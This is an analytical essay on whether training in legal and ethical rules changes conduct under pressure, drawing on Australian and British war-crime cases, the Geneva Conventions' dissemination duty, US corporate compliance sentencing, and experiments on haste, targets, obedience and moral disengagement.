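# Does training in legal and ethical commitments hold under operational pressure?

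## What this training is meant to do and how its effect is measured

Training in legal and ethical commitments is meant to get an organisation's people to keep the rules that bind it. Armies teach soldiers the law of war, companies run courses on bribery, police forces teach officers when they may use force, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers teach staff about the safety promises they have published. These rules are easy to keep when there is no pressure to break them, so the test of the training is whether people still keep them when faced with danger, a deadline, a sales target or a superior's order.

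A grave example comes from Australia's special forces in Afghanistan. In November 2020, the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force reported on an inquiry into rumours of war crimes there between 2005 and 2016. Hare's *Australia/Afghanistan, Inquiry into the Conduct of Australian Defence Forces* reprints the main findings as a teaching case. The inquiry found credible information that some patrol commanders, who were corporals or sergeants, had required junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner to get their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". This reportedly happened after the patrol had secured the compound and had the prisoner under its control. A weapon or radio was then placed beside the body for photographs, and the patrol prepared a cover story.

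Everyone knew that a soldier may not kill a prisoner, so ignorance of the rule does not explain this. The force had trained its members extensively on the subject, and no witness told the inquiry that he had misunderstood it. The inquiry attributed subordinates' compliance to other causes. A junior trooper saw his patrol commander as a "demigod" who could make or break his career. He had worked for years to enter the regiment and dreaded being labelled a "lemon". He was also far from the norms of ordinary Australian life.

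The inquiry was not a criminal trial and found nobody guilty. Australian police have since charged two veterans of the campaign with war crime murder, according to KIOS's *Australia charges ex‑soldier with 5 war‑crime murders in Afghanistan* (2026); the first has pleaded not guilty, and as of April 2026 prosecutors had yet to prove the charges against the second.

The case can't show whether the training failed, because it offers no comparison with similar soldiers who had less training or none. The inquiry counted 25 perpetrators and noted that the vast majority of special forces personnel went to Afghanistan repeatedly without committing war crimes. Training may have held many of them back, or they may have behaved just as well without it. The question is therefore whether training changes what people do when they would lose something by keeping a rule, and if so, for how long and under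 what conditions.

### Commitments, pressure and training

Here, a commitment means a rule that an organisation has bound itself or its staff to keep, whether by law, a code of conduct or a published promise. Examples include the ban on killing prisoners, a company's rule against gifts to officials, and an AI developer's public promise to test a model for certain dangers before release.

Operational pressure is anything in the work that makes a commitment harder to keep at the moment of decision, most obviously danger and exhaustion. In September 2011 Alexander Blackman, a sergeant in the Royal Marines, shot a badly wounded and disarmed insurgent in Helmand. The Court Martial Appeal Court's *R v Blackman* (2017) lists the conditions he had been living under: 16 marines at a post where the previous group had 25, patrols of five to ten hours a day in heat normally above 50 degrees, a roadside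 bomb exploding every 16 hours on average, and the death of the young officer he relied on. In the Australian cases, the inquiry described pressure that came from rank and the wish to belong, and it insisted that none of the cases involved a disputable decision in the heat of battle. Both kinds of pressure count, and training that prepares someone for one may do little for the other.

Training means organised teaching or practice meant to ensure that people know a commitment, accept it and act on it. Examples include lectures, online courses and realistic rehearsals of difficult decisions. Organisations also influence conduct through selection (whom they let in), supervision (who watches and how closely) and punishment (what happens after a breach), which are easy to confuse with training because they usually accompany it.

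The Blackman case shows how much can depend on supervision. In *Blackman, R. v* (2014), an earlier appeal, the Courts Martial Appeal Court found it difficult to see how training could be enough unless a senior commander regularly visited, talked to the man in charge and observed the strain on him. Forces News' *Alexander Blackman* reports that a Ministry of Defence review reached a similar view of his whole company, which lacked adequate face-to-face supervision, so warning signs went unnoticed. The court martial had also wanted its sentence to act as a deterrent. In Australia, the defence chief has acknowledged findings that the military effectively lost control of its special forces in Afghanistan, according to AAP's *Consequences murky for out-of-control special forces* (2026). That is a failure of command, and better teaching of the Geneva Conventions would not obviously have fixed it.

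Distinguishing training from other measures matters when reading the evidence, because after a scandal an organisation will often retrain its staff, replace their managers and discipline the culprits within the same year. If breaches then fall, people credit the training, though any of the other measures could have caused the drop.

### Four outcomes, in rising order of weight

Researchers measure the effect of training on four kinds of outcome. The weakest evidence is knowledge of the rule, which a written test can establish. Blackman knew the rule. A patrol member's helmet camera recorded him telling the patrol, moments after he fired, "I've just broke the Geneva Convention". He is a poor test of training, however, because he had missed part of his pre-deployment course, and the court later replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter because a mental disorder had substantially impaired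 his judgement and self-control. In a November 2025 statement on the treatment of detainees, a British minister acknowledged that doctrine is effective only as far as personnel understand it and put it into practice (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th November 2025*, 2025). The British Army was then reviewing all of its operational law training.

Researchers also measure attitudes and intentions by asking people what they think is right or what they would do. Andrew Bell, a researcher at the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked American officer trainees to rate on a five-point scale whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. Such questions add to what a knowledge test measures, because a trainee can know the law and still think it foolish. But the trainee faces no consequences for the answer, since he is not under fire and no patrol commander is waiting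 to see what he does.

Self-reported conduct is a person's account of what they or their unit did. It concerns real situations, but it depends on memory and honesty, and people who have broken a rule have the strongest reasons to stay silent about it. For this reason, *Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025), a trial of ethics training for traffic police in Ghana, used both survey questions and a game in which officers could earn money by lying about coin flips.

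The strongest evidence, and the hardest to get, is conduct at work recorded by someone other than the trained person, by a camera, or in a case file. Blackman reported over the radio that the insurgent was dead, and the killing came to light only a year later, when investigators working on an unrelated matter found a video of it. The Australian inquiry thought official helmet cameras would do more than perhaps any other single measure to ensure the lawful use of force.

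Success on one outcome does not ensure success on the next. People who know a rule may disagree with it, and those who accept it may still break it under the pressure of the moment. They may also misreport their conduct to look good. Effects on different outcomes can also last for different lengths of time. In the Ghanaian trial, attitudes still differed 20 months after the course, while the change in work on the road was concentrated in the first three months.

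A completion rate records only that people attended a session or clicked to the end of a course, so it measures none of the four. Every member of a force may complete the course and know the rule no better than before, and the Australian case shows that even a force that knows the rule thoroughly can contain patrols that break it.

### Why reported violations can rise when training works

Many organisations count reported breaches, but this count is not a direct measure of conduct because it equals the number of breaches multiplied by the share that somebody reports. Suppose a force commits 100 breaches a year and its members report one in ten, so headquarters sees 10. If training then cuts breaches to 80 and also persuades members to report one in four, headquarters sees 20, twice as many as before, even though breaches have fallen by a fifth.

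Taking a low count of reported violations as evidence of good conduct is the more dangerous error. The Australian task group had quick assessments, inquiry officers and routine operational reports, but these failed to detect the killings. According to the extracts that Hare reprints, staff routinely embellished reports, often in stock phrases, to show compliance with the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when its members may shoot) and to keep higher headquarters from asking questions. Legal officers contributed by explaining what a report needed to contain. Assessors tended to dismiss complaints by local people as insurgent propaganda. Under such conditions, a low count is almost no evidence of how soldiers behaved. Even the inquiry, which had far stronger powers, was unsure of its comparison between units. It found a consistent pattern of misbehaviour in parts of the Special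 Air Service Regiment and none in the 2nd Commando Regiment. It attributed the difference mainly to the commandos' officers, who had stayed in practical command, but could not rule out that it had simply been less successful in breaking the commandos' code of silence.

A rise in reports may mean that breaches have risen or that people are more willing to report them. To tell which, a researcher needs a second measure that does not depend on willingness to report, such as camera footage or inspections at random times. It also helps to know what each record represents. Harris and colleagues treat a rise in cases that traffic officers filed against drivers as a possible improvement, because an officer who takes a bribe usually files nothing.

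### Three research designs and what can go wrong with them

The simplest design is a survey that asks a group the same questions before and after training. A survey of an American brigade in Iraq took this form. The design's main weakness is that circumstances change between the two rounds of questions. For example, the United States changed its counterinsurgency policy in 2006, so soldiers who took a course in 2005 and answered questions in 2007 might have shown more concern for civilians because their orders were different. People may also give the answer they think the organisation approves of, and an ethics course makes this problem worse by teaching them which answer that is. Anonymous questionnaires reduce this problem but do not remove it.

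Comparing differently trained groups over the same period helps control for changed circumstances. Bell surveyed 1,126 trainees, each at the start or the end of one of three American officer programmes: the four-year Military Academy, a part-time programme at civilian universities and a three-month officer school. All three teach the same norms, but the academy spends many more hours on them. At the start, trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their own unit's safety first. By the end, the academy's cadets put protecting civilians first, while the other two groups' views on this question had changed slightly or not at all. Civilian students showed no such change during university, so it is unlikely that the cadets' views changed merely because they had matured.

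This design can't exclude self-selection. Young people who choose four years at a military academy may be more willing than others to adopt its values, and those who dislike them may leave before the final survey. The academy also differs from a three-month course in many ways besides the hours spent teaching law. Bell's evidence on conduct is weaker still. He asked combat veterans about their former leaders, and they recalled academy graduates enforcing humanitarian law more often than other leaders, but the differences in how much those leaders stressed values and put civilians first were not statistically significant at conventional levels. He also found a very strong link between leaders who stressed ethics and units that protected civilians. But the same veteran described both the leader and the unit, and someone who admired his lieutenant could well have remembered both favorably.

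In a randomised trial, chance decides who is offered training. With enough people or units, the two groups will be alike on average in character, experience and circumstances, including in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is caused by the offer. Randomisation is the best protection against self-selection and changed circumstances. It does not stop trained people from giving the answers they know are approved, because they have still taken the course and know what it was for. If a trial finds better attitudes in a questionnaire, the difference can be attributed to the offer of training, but it may reflect knowledge of the approved answers rather than a change in attitudes.

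Trials have practical weaknesses as well. People talk to their colleagues, so researchers often randomise whole units to keep the training from reaching the comparison group, which leaves few units to compare. People also drop out before the final survey, which biases the results if the dropouts differ between the groups. Some people who are offered the training never attend.

### When only some of those offered training attend

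Suppose a force randomly chooses which of its units are offered training. Half the members of those units attend, and nobody in the other units does. A year later, 15 per cent of people in the units offered training have committed a breach, compared with 20 per cent in the other units.

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcome between all those offered the training and all those not offered it, whether or not they attended. Here it is a fall of 5 percentage points. Since only half the members attended, that average mixes people whom the course could have changed with people who never saw it. The effect on those trained corrects for this:

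effect on those trained = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (attendance where offered − attendance where not offered)

With the figures above, this is 5 ÷ (0.5 − 0) = 10 percentage points. Half the people improved by 10 points and the other half did not improve, so the average improvement is 5 points.

Comparing people who attended the training with people who did not can give a misleading result, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose the half who attended were more careful, and 16 per cent of them would have committed a breach without training, compared with 24 per cent of the others. If the course lowers the attenders' rate by 10 points to 6 per cent and the others stay at 24 per cent, a direct comparison gives an apparent benefit of 18 points, 8 of which come from self-selection.

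A commander who wants to know what the programme achieved as it was actually run can use the 5-point figure. The 10-point figure is more relevant to one who is thinking of making attendance compulsory, though people who stayed away might have got less out of the course than those who came.

The division is valid only if the offer did not affect the untrained members of those units. If trained members influence their colleagues, the formula attributes the whole improvement to those who were trained. If the course lowered breaches by 6 points among trained members and their example lowered breaches by 4 points among the rest, the average reduction would again be 5 points and the formula would again give 10, although the true effect on trained members was 6. Harris and colleagues, who trained only about half the officers in their chosen districts, report both kinds of estimate and found no evidence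 of such spillover.

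## The legal duty to train soldiers and employees

States must teach their soldiers the law of war, whether or not anyone has measured its effects on them. This duty comes from treaties, above all the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified. American companies have no comparable general duty, but they have a financial reason to train employees, because courts and prosecutors may treat a company that broke the law more leniently if it had an effective compliance programme. Such a programme consists of the policies, training, monitoring, reporting channels and discipline a company uses to try to keep its staff within the rules.

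### What the Geneva Conventions require

International humanitarian law is the law that limits how armed forces fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. Lawyers call the duty to spread knowledge of it "dissemination". According to *The Obligation to Disseminate International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal factsheet by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the duty appears in almost identical words in all four Conventions:

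- Article 47 of the First Convention, on wounded and sick soldiers on land
- Article 48 of the Second, on the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea
- Article 127 of the Third, on prisoners of war
- Article 144 of the Fourth, on civilians

Each article requires states to spread the text of its Convention "as widely as possible", in peace and in war. In particular, states must include it in their programmes of military and, "if possible", civil instruction, so that all their armed forces and the entire population learn its principles. The duty applies in peacetime because teaching that began only after a war had started would come too late.

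The words "if possible" apply only to teaching civilians. They were included because provinces control education in some federal countries, and a few delegations did not want the central government to promise something it could not order, not because the drafters cared less about teaching civilians. The ICRC's original commentary on the First Convention, *Article 47* (1952), called these constitutional concerns open to question and described the duty itself as "general and absolute".

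The training duty is stricter for people who hold others in custody. Under the Third Convention, any authority responsible for prisoners of war must have the text and receive special instruction in it. The officer in charge of a camp must make sure that the staff and guards know the Convention, and is responsible for applying it. The camp must also post the text where prisoners can read it. The Fourth Convention places similar duties on civilian, military and police authorities who take charge of civilians, especially in places of internment.

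The Conventions do not specify how much to teach everyone else. The 1952 commentary suggested adapting the instruction to rank. Recruits might need only the guiding principles, such as protecting the wounded and respecting the red cross emblem, while commanding officers needed very thorough knowledge. It also recommended refresher courses on mobilisation.

### Commanders, lawyers and armed groups

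Protocol I, one of two Additional Protocols that states adopted in 1977, covers wars between states and names the people who must carry out the duty. Article 83 repeats the general obligation and requires the responsible authorities to know the text fully. Article 87 requires commanders to ensure that the people under them know their obligations. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, to advise on applying the law and recommend suitable instruction for the troops. A lawyer may therefore design or give the lesson, but the commander must still ensure that the unit has learned it.

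Protocol II covers certain conflicts within a state between government forces and organised armed groups. Its Article 19 is a single sentence: "This Protocol shall be disseminated as widely as possible." It does not mention military courses, commanders or legal advisers. Pakistan's delegation proposed the sentence at the final session to replace a separate draft article. *Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law* (2015), by the legal scholar Elizabeth Stubbins Bates, records that the conference adopted the simplified text by consensus.

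Customary law, which binds states through their general practice even without a treaty, fills part of this gap. Under Rule 142 of the ICRC's study of customary humanitarian law, states and parties to a conflict must instruct their armed forces in the law. These parties include armed groups, which cannot ratify treaties. Rule 143 requires states only to encourage the teaching of the law to civilians. The ICRC bases these conclusions on states' official statements, military manuals and legislation, and on the teaching they actually do. The study is influential, but it is the ICRC's reading of state practice and does not bind states by itself.

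The customary rules matter for the United States, which has ratified the four Conventions but neither Protocol. Two announcements by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in 2025 concerned military lawyers and training, but neither changed the duty to train under the Geneva Conventions. In February he said in an official statement that he was seeking new judge advocates general, the most senior uniformed lawyers, for the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Associated Press reported that he did not want them to be roadblocks to presidential orders. In a September speech to senior officers, he promised to cut mandatory training and attacked "stupid rules of engagement". It is unclear from that general promise whether soldiers will receive less instruction in the law of war.

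### What each state decides for itself

The treaties ask for the widest possible dissemination, which leaves states considerable leeway in how they go about it. The Geneva Conventions do not specify training hours, a teaching method or a test. The amended protocol on landmines and booby traps to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is more specific and requires training to match each person's duties and responsibilities. The ICRC goes further and recommends working the law into handbooks, exercises, operational planning and rules of engagement.

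Practice varies accordingly. Crimes of War, an educational website on the laws of war, describes forces that build legal problems into their exercises and others that rely on classroom presentations. Some bring in military assistance teams from other countries. Others offer little or no training, and a few do not know that this body of law exists. A force that does not know the law exists is plainly in breach, but it is much harder to say whether a state that gives its recruits one lecture has done enough.

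No international body inspects the training. Stubbins Bates therefore proposed a standard form for states to report what they teach, so that states and researchers could compare methods. When she wrote, the ICRC and the Swiss government were consulting states on voluntary reporting and regular discussions. The ICRC still describes the reports on national implementation as voluntary in its 2026 factsheet, so a state can say that it trains its soldiers without disclosing the course, the attendance or the results.

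### From spreading the text to integrating the law

The duty to disseminate grew out of a belief that widespread teaching would produce the right convictions, which would in turn produce the right conduct. In 1869 Gustave Moynier, one of the Red Cross's early leaders, argued that the original Geneva Convention would work only if its spirit entered the customs of soldiers and of the whole population, which called for active propaganda. The ICRC still took much the same view in 1952. It called ignorance one of the Conventions' worst enemies, and thought the best guarantee of respect for them was people who knew the text and shared its sentiments. Both Moynier and the ICRC wanted soldiers to do more than recite articles.

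Stubbins Bates criticises this chain of assumptions. In a 2015 article, she argues that the sparse wording of the duty reflects a past belief that dissemination alone would do much to prevent violations, and that later scholarship has shown dissemination is insufficient. In her doctoral thesis, *Solving the Conundrum between Military Training, Prevention and Compliance* (2018), she goes further and says that nobody has fully explained or empirically proved the link between training and compliance. Military culture, the way soldiers talk about the law and the enemy, and moral disengagement (the reasoning by which people excuse conduct they would otherwise condemn) may cause more violations than ignorance does.

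She argues that knowing the rules may be necessary without being enough, so teaching them does not by itself prevent violations. She does not conclude that states can stop training, and investigators have implicated deficient instruction in the killing of civilians and the torture of detainees.

Vague rules also make training difficult. The ban on killing prisoners is clear, and an instructor can teach it as a flat prohibition. Other rules use words such as "excessive" or "reasonable", which leave much to the judgement of individual soldiers and officers. An officer who has memorised the rule must still decide how much expected harm to civilians is excessive in a particular attack. Stubbins Bates draws here on the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, who warned in 1952 against presenting disputed interpretations as settled law. His advice implies that soldiers need practice in making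 such judgements, and honest teaching about where the law is unsettled.

In her case study of the British Army, Stubbins Bates found that officials repeatedly claimed that training was taking place or that reforms were complete, while similar violations recurred and there was little transparency. She also identified a "legal siege" discourse, which resists accountability and risks alienating soldiers from the law they are supposed to follow. The latest reforms she examined provided comprehensive instruction, but she thought they came late. The violations may partly reflect lessons that the army taught badly or not at all, which is a reason to distrust unsupported claims that training has happened.

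The ICRC has since changed its account of the duty. Between 2016 and 2025 it published new commentaries on all four Conventions, beginning with the First. Cameron, Demeyere and colleagues (2017), who were legal advisers on the project, explain the change in *The Updated Commentary on the First Geneva Convention*. The older commentary reflected the drafters' conviction that spreading knowledge of the law would by itself produce respect for it. The new one takes account of research indicating that knowledge alone does not produce a favourable attitude to a rule, and that doctrine, education, training, equipment and sanctions all shape how armed people behave.

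The ICRC's answer, which it calls "integration", is that armed forces should build the law into everything they do, including how they plan and make decisions, rather than teach it as an abstract and separate subject. For prisoners, doctrine might turn the ban on mistreatment into a procedure for searching, recording and handing over each captive. Patrols would rehearse the procedure as part of an assault exercise, so that taking prisoners became as familiar as clearing a building. The force would equip them with restraints, a radio and transport, because a patrol that cannot move its captives is more tempted to get rid of them. It would also punish breaches, including those by superiors who ordered or covered up an abuse.

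Integration fits the Australian case better than dissemination, because the patrols that killed prisoners already knew the rule against it. But integration also makes training harder to evaluate, because an army that follows this model changes its doctrine, equipment and discipline at the same time as its courses.

Whether states must follow the integration model is open to argument. Article 47 requires states to spread a text and include it in instruction, and its wording alone supports a narrow reading, on which a state complies by doing just that. The ICRC reads the duty together with the wider obligation to respect and ensure respect for the law, and concludes that dissemination must be effective. This broader reading better explains why states accepted the duty. But Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that the ICRC did not formally consult states in drafting the new commentary, and they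 present it as guidance, not as the final word.

### Why American companies train

In the United States, the main legal reason for corporate training is that it can help a convicted company get a lower fine. Section 8B2.1 of the US Sentencing Guidelines, which advise federal judges on sentences, describes the compliance and ethics programme that can earn this reduction. The company must take reasonable steps to communicate its standards "periodically and in a practical manner", by conducting effective training programmes and giving people information suited to their roles. The training must reach the board, senior managers, employees and, where appropriate, outside agents.

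The possible saving is large. A judge starts with a base fine, which depends on the offence and the money involved, and multiplies it by a range that depends on the company's culpability score. The score starts at 5 points and rises or falls with the circumstances. An effective programme takes off 3 points. If nothing else changes the score, the calculation for a base fine of $10 million is:

- without an effective programme: score 5, multiplier 1.0 to 2.0, fine range $10 million to $20 million
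- with one: score 2, multiplier 0.4 to 0.8, fine range $4 million to $8 million

Training alone does not earn the reduction. The company also needs monitoring, a way for staff to report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation, suitable incentives and discipline, and a proper response when it discovers an offence. It loses the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence to the authorities, and usually if senior executives took part in the offence.

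Judges have rarely granted this reduction. In its 2022 review of thirty years of organisational sentencing, the US Sentencing Commission counted only 11 reductions for an effective programme among 4,946 sentenced organisations. Such programmes may still be worthwhile, since companies with good ones may commit fewer crimes or persuade prosecutors not to charge them. The bigger reward for training therefore probably comes earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

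The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, revised in September 2024, tells prosecutors how to judge a company's compliance programme. Their assessment can affect whether they charge the company, what penalty they seek and whether they impose outside monitoring. They are to ask whether the company tailored its training to staff in high-risk jobs, whether supervisors received different training, and whether the lessons drew on earlier incidents. They are also to ask whether the language and format suited the audience and whether employees could ask questions. To assess results, they ask whether the company tested what employees had learned, what it did about those who failed, and whether it has evaluated the training's effect on employees' behaviour or on operations. The department added that last question in 2020.

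A record of training can help a company avoid prosecution even when the training fails to stop an employee from breaking the law. In 2012 Garth Peterson, a former managing director at Morgan Stanley, pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's internal controls in a scheme that enriched himself and a Chinese official. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the bank, noting that Morgan Stanley had trained Peterson on the anti-bribery law seven times and reminded him to comply with it at least 35 times.

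Critics argue that this rewards the appearance of training. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that internal compliance structures may largely be window dressing that lets companies reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. A prosecutor can easily see that employees completed a course, but can rarely see how they would have behaved without it. A company that wants the cheapest protection will therefore spend on whatever it can document.

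The Peterson case cannot settle the matter. Prosecutors also credited the bank's monitoring, its disclosure of the misconduct and its cooperation, and the same courses may have deterred other employees without leaving any record of it. Companies would also have less reason to invest in prevention if the law gave them no credit once a single employee had offended. But a policy that protects companies for good programmes needs a way to identify them, and Peterson's completion of seven courses is poor evidence that an eighth would have worked.

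### Teaching or proof that it worked

The Geneva Conventions unconditionally require states to teach their rules, a duty known as dissemination, but do not require proof that the teaching works. A state that teaches nothing therefore breaches this duty even if its soldiers behave well. If its soldiers kill prisoners, a state has broken the rules on prisoners but may still have met its duty to teach. The ICRC demands that dissemination be effective, which would tie the duty more closely to results, but there is no agreed measure of effectiveness and no inspector to assess it.

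American law leaves most companies free to train or not, but prosecutors and courts may assess a programme's effectiveness when a company is in trouble. The standard is higher on paper but still does not require proof. Under section 8B2.1 of the US Sentencing Guidelines, a programme must be "generally effective", and failure to prevent the offence in question does not necessarily disqualify it. This is fair to a company with one determined offender among thousands of staff, but it also lets a company claim an effective programme without ever having compared trained employees with untrained ones. Prosecutors ask about both learning and behaviour. Test scores are evidence only of learning, and the Justice Department has set no minimum standard of evidence for behaviour.

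## How pressure leads people to break rules they know

Garth Peterson had taken seven courses on the anti-bribery law, and the Australian patrol commanders had trained extensively in the law of war. People who know a rule may still break it because they do not notice that it applies to their situation. They may also notice but reinterpret the act so that it no longer seems wrong, or break the rule knowingly because they are unwilling to accept the consequences of following it. The difference matters for training because a reminder might help someone who would otherwise overlook a rule, but it would do little for someone who has already decided to lie.

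Psychologists have studied these failures in experiments on haste, targets, orders and self-justification. Most participants were students or paid volunteers with little to lose, so the experiments are better evidence of how pressure leads people to break rules than of how often it does so in an army or a company.

### Haste

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, tested whether being in a hurry stops people from helping a stranger. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk, either about jobs for seminary graduates or about the Good Samaritan, the biblical traveller who helps a wounded man after two religious officials walk past him. An assistant then sent each student to another building to record the talk. He told some that they were late, some that the people there were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare.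 On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered some help, compared with 45 per cent of those in a moderate hurry and 10 per cent of those who were late. The groups were very small, and the 10 per cent was one student out of ten. An error in the random assignment also put too many students in the middle group. A direct replication is hard to find.

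In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students said that, on reflection, the man might have needed help. Some had not realized this as they passed him, so they never saw that they had an ethical decision to make. Others arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop because the experimenter was relying on them to be on time. Haste therefore appears to make some people overlook an ethical decision and others knowingly fail to help. It is uncertain how many students were in each group, since one who had knowingly walked past a sick man had good reason to say he had not understood what he saw.

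The topic of the talk is more relevant to training, because preparing a talk on the Good Samaritan is a strong reminder of the duty to help. Ten of the 19 students with that topic offered help, compared with six of the 21 with the other topic. The difference was not statistically significant, and Darley and Batson concluded that such reminders have less influence than they had expected. But the result is poor evidence that reminders fail, because the study was too small to rule out a large effect. On a rough calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 6-point fall in helping to a 54-point rise.

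Experiments with money show why such results need repeating. In 2012, researchers reported that players who had to decide quickly gave more to a common pot than players who had to wait, but they had left out players who missed the time limit. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* explains that this raised concerns about the random assignment, since the players who remained in the two groups might no longer be alike. When 21 research teams repeated the experiment and included every player, time pressure made practically no difference to how much people gave. That does not refute the seminary result, because the players knew they had a choice to make, whereas a hurried student might not have noticed that he had one.

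Telling people about the danger of haste may do little. Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, had people read about the seminary experiment and then predict who would help in similar situations, but the readers applied its lesson only weakly. Someone who does not expect a deadline to affect behaviour is unlikely to take precautions against it.

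### Targets

In a sales office or a laboratory, people usually have time to think about a false report. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds of a game in which they made words from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best and set the other two groups a target of nine words a round, which only about a tenth of players had reached in a pilot study. Players in one of the groups with a target also earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

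The students then had at least 25 minutes to check their work with dictionaries, and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They put their workbooks and reports in separate sealed boxes, so it seemed nobody could catch a false claim. But each student had a different set of letters in the final round, which let the researchers match each workbook to its report without learning anyone's name.

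The share of students who claimed nine words at least once when they had made fewer was:

- 10.5 per cent of those told to do their best
- 22.7 per cent of those with an unpaid target
- 30.2 per cent of those with a paid target

Students were especially tempted to overstate their results when they fell just short. Those who had made exactly eight valid words falsely claimed a ninth in 15 per cent of cases when they had no target, 34 per cent when they had an unpaid target and 48 per cent when they were paid for reaching it. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and a narrow failure is harder to admit.

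Most of these students probably knew they were lying. If they had just miscounted, they would have understated their results about as often as they overstated them. Students without a target did roughly that, but students with targets erred mainly in their own favour.

Targets may encourage lying even when no money is attached. The difference between paid and unpaid targets was not significant, although an earlier version of the research, *The Dark Side of Goal Setting*, had reported a stronger effect for paid ones. But the share of students who overstated their performance was only just significantly higher with an unpaid target than with no target, and only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the expected direction. The evidence that paid targets encourage lying is stronger. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes a later experiment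 with 159 undergraduates that also found more cheating under high targets, with the effect growing as one target followed another.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accept that specific, difficult goals improve performance, but argue that the side effects are systematic and that managers set too many goals. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed much of goal-setting theory, replied that the critics relied too heavily on anecdotes. The best-known company cases do lack a comparison group. In the early 1990s, Sears set difficult goals for the service advisers in its car-repair shops, and California regulators found that the shops performed unnecessary repairs 90 per cent of the time. Sears's chairman admitted that the goals had created an environment in which "mistakes did occur". The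 case is consistent with the experiment, but nobody knows how many unnecessary repairs the shops would have made without the goals.

The participants were anonymous, which also limits the finding. Schweitzer and colleagues expect targets to do less harm where others can easily check the work, so their result applies best to people who report on themselves, such as consultants recording their hours. Even in the group paid for meeting targets, about 70 per cent never overstated their results.

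### Orders from an authority

A superior can put more pressure on someone than a target can, because a superior can also appear to take responsibility for the act. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and raising the voltage each time, up to 450. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. When a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. In the first version, the actor sat in another room and pounded on the wall in protest, and 26 of 40 men went on to 450 volts.

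Obedience in Milgram's experiments depended heavily on the setup. When the volunteer had to press the learner's hand onto the shock plate himself, only 30 per cent obeyed to the end. When two other supposed volunteers refused to go on, 10 per cent obeyed to the end. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, complains that people usually cite Milgram as proof that authority can make good people cruel, and overlook how many refused when they had to inflict the pain directly and see it.

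Ethics rules have kept American researchers from repeating the full experiment. In 2009 Jerry Burger published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. In the comparable version of Milgram's experiment, 33 of 40 men had continued beyond this point, and 26 of those 33 had continued to the end. In Burger's main condition, 28 of 40 people were ready to continue. In a further condition, another supposed volunteer refused to go on. Miller notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that this did not significantly reduce obedience. Milgram had found a much larger effect, but in his version two people refused.

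Elms (2009) questioned how fully Burger had replicated Milgram's experiment. Burger measured whether people were willing to pass one point, and relied on Milgram's data to suggest what they would do after it. He also screened out volunteers who might find the experiment too distressing, and they might have been the most likely to refuse. His result is good evidence that people still obey the early orders, but weak evidence about whether they would obey the final ones.

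A 2015 replication led by Dariusz Doliński found higher obedience than Milgram did, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?*, but it also used lower shock levels, so its result should not be compared with the share of Milgram's volunteers who reached 450 volts. According to the same article, 1980s replications of Solomon Asch's classic experiment on conformity to a group found hardly any conformity, so a famous old result may no longer hold.

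Milgram's volunteers noticed that something was wrong, since many protested and showed distress while they continued. Milgram thought they had come to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter, who had said he was responsible, and so saw the act as his. Others may have known they were doing wrong but been unable to bring themselves to refuse. Some may have suspected that the shocks were fake, in which case they were not knowingly hurting anyone. In a follow-up questionnaire, only a little over half of the volunteers said they had fully believed the shocks were painful.

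A junior trooper in the Australian killings had more reason to obey than a volunteer in the experiment, because refusing his patrol commander put his career at risk, while the volunteer could walk out and never see the experimenter again. But the trooper also had more reason to refuse, since he had a clear rule against killing prisoners and the volunteer had no rule about when to stop. Bandura adds that real superiors rarely accept responsibility as openly as Milgram's experimenter did. They tend to hint at what they want and avoid asking questions whose answers would incriminate them. A course on refusing unlawful orders that uses only explicit orders as examples may therefore leave out the usual case.

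### Moral disengagement

Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, gives a general account of how people with sound moral standards come to do harm. In his theory, people normally restrain themselves because they expect to feel guilt or self-contempt if they violate their own standards. But this restraint works only when something activates it, and people can switch it off with excuses. He calls this moral disengagement, and groups the excuses by what they change:

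- the act, by giving it a worthy purpose, a harmless name or a comparison with something worse, as when a bombing mission becomes "servicing the target"
- the person's own part in it, by blaming orders or sharing the responsibility with a group
- the consequences, by ignoring, minimising or disbelieving them
- the victims, by denying their humanity or blaming them for what happens to them

The change is often gradual. People begin with milder acts that cause them some discomfort, and the discomfort fades with repetition. Bandura cites a prison guard who strapped condemned prisoners' legs to the chair at 126 executions. At first the guard thought about it when he got home, but in the end "it was just another job". He also said he was not the executioner, because he had never pulled the trigger.

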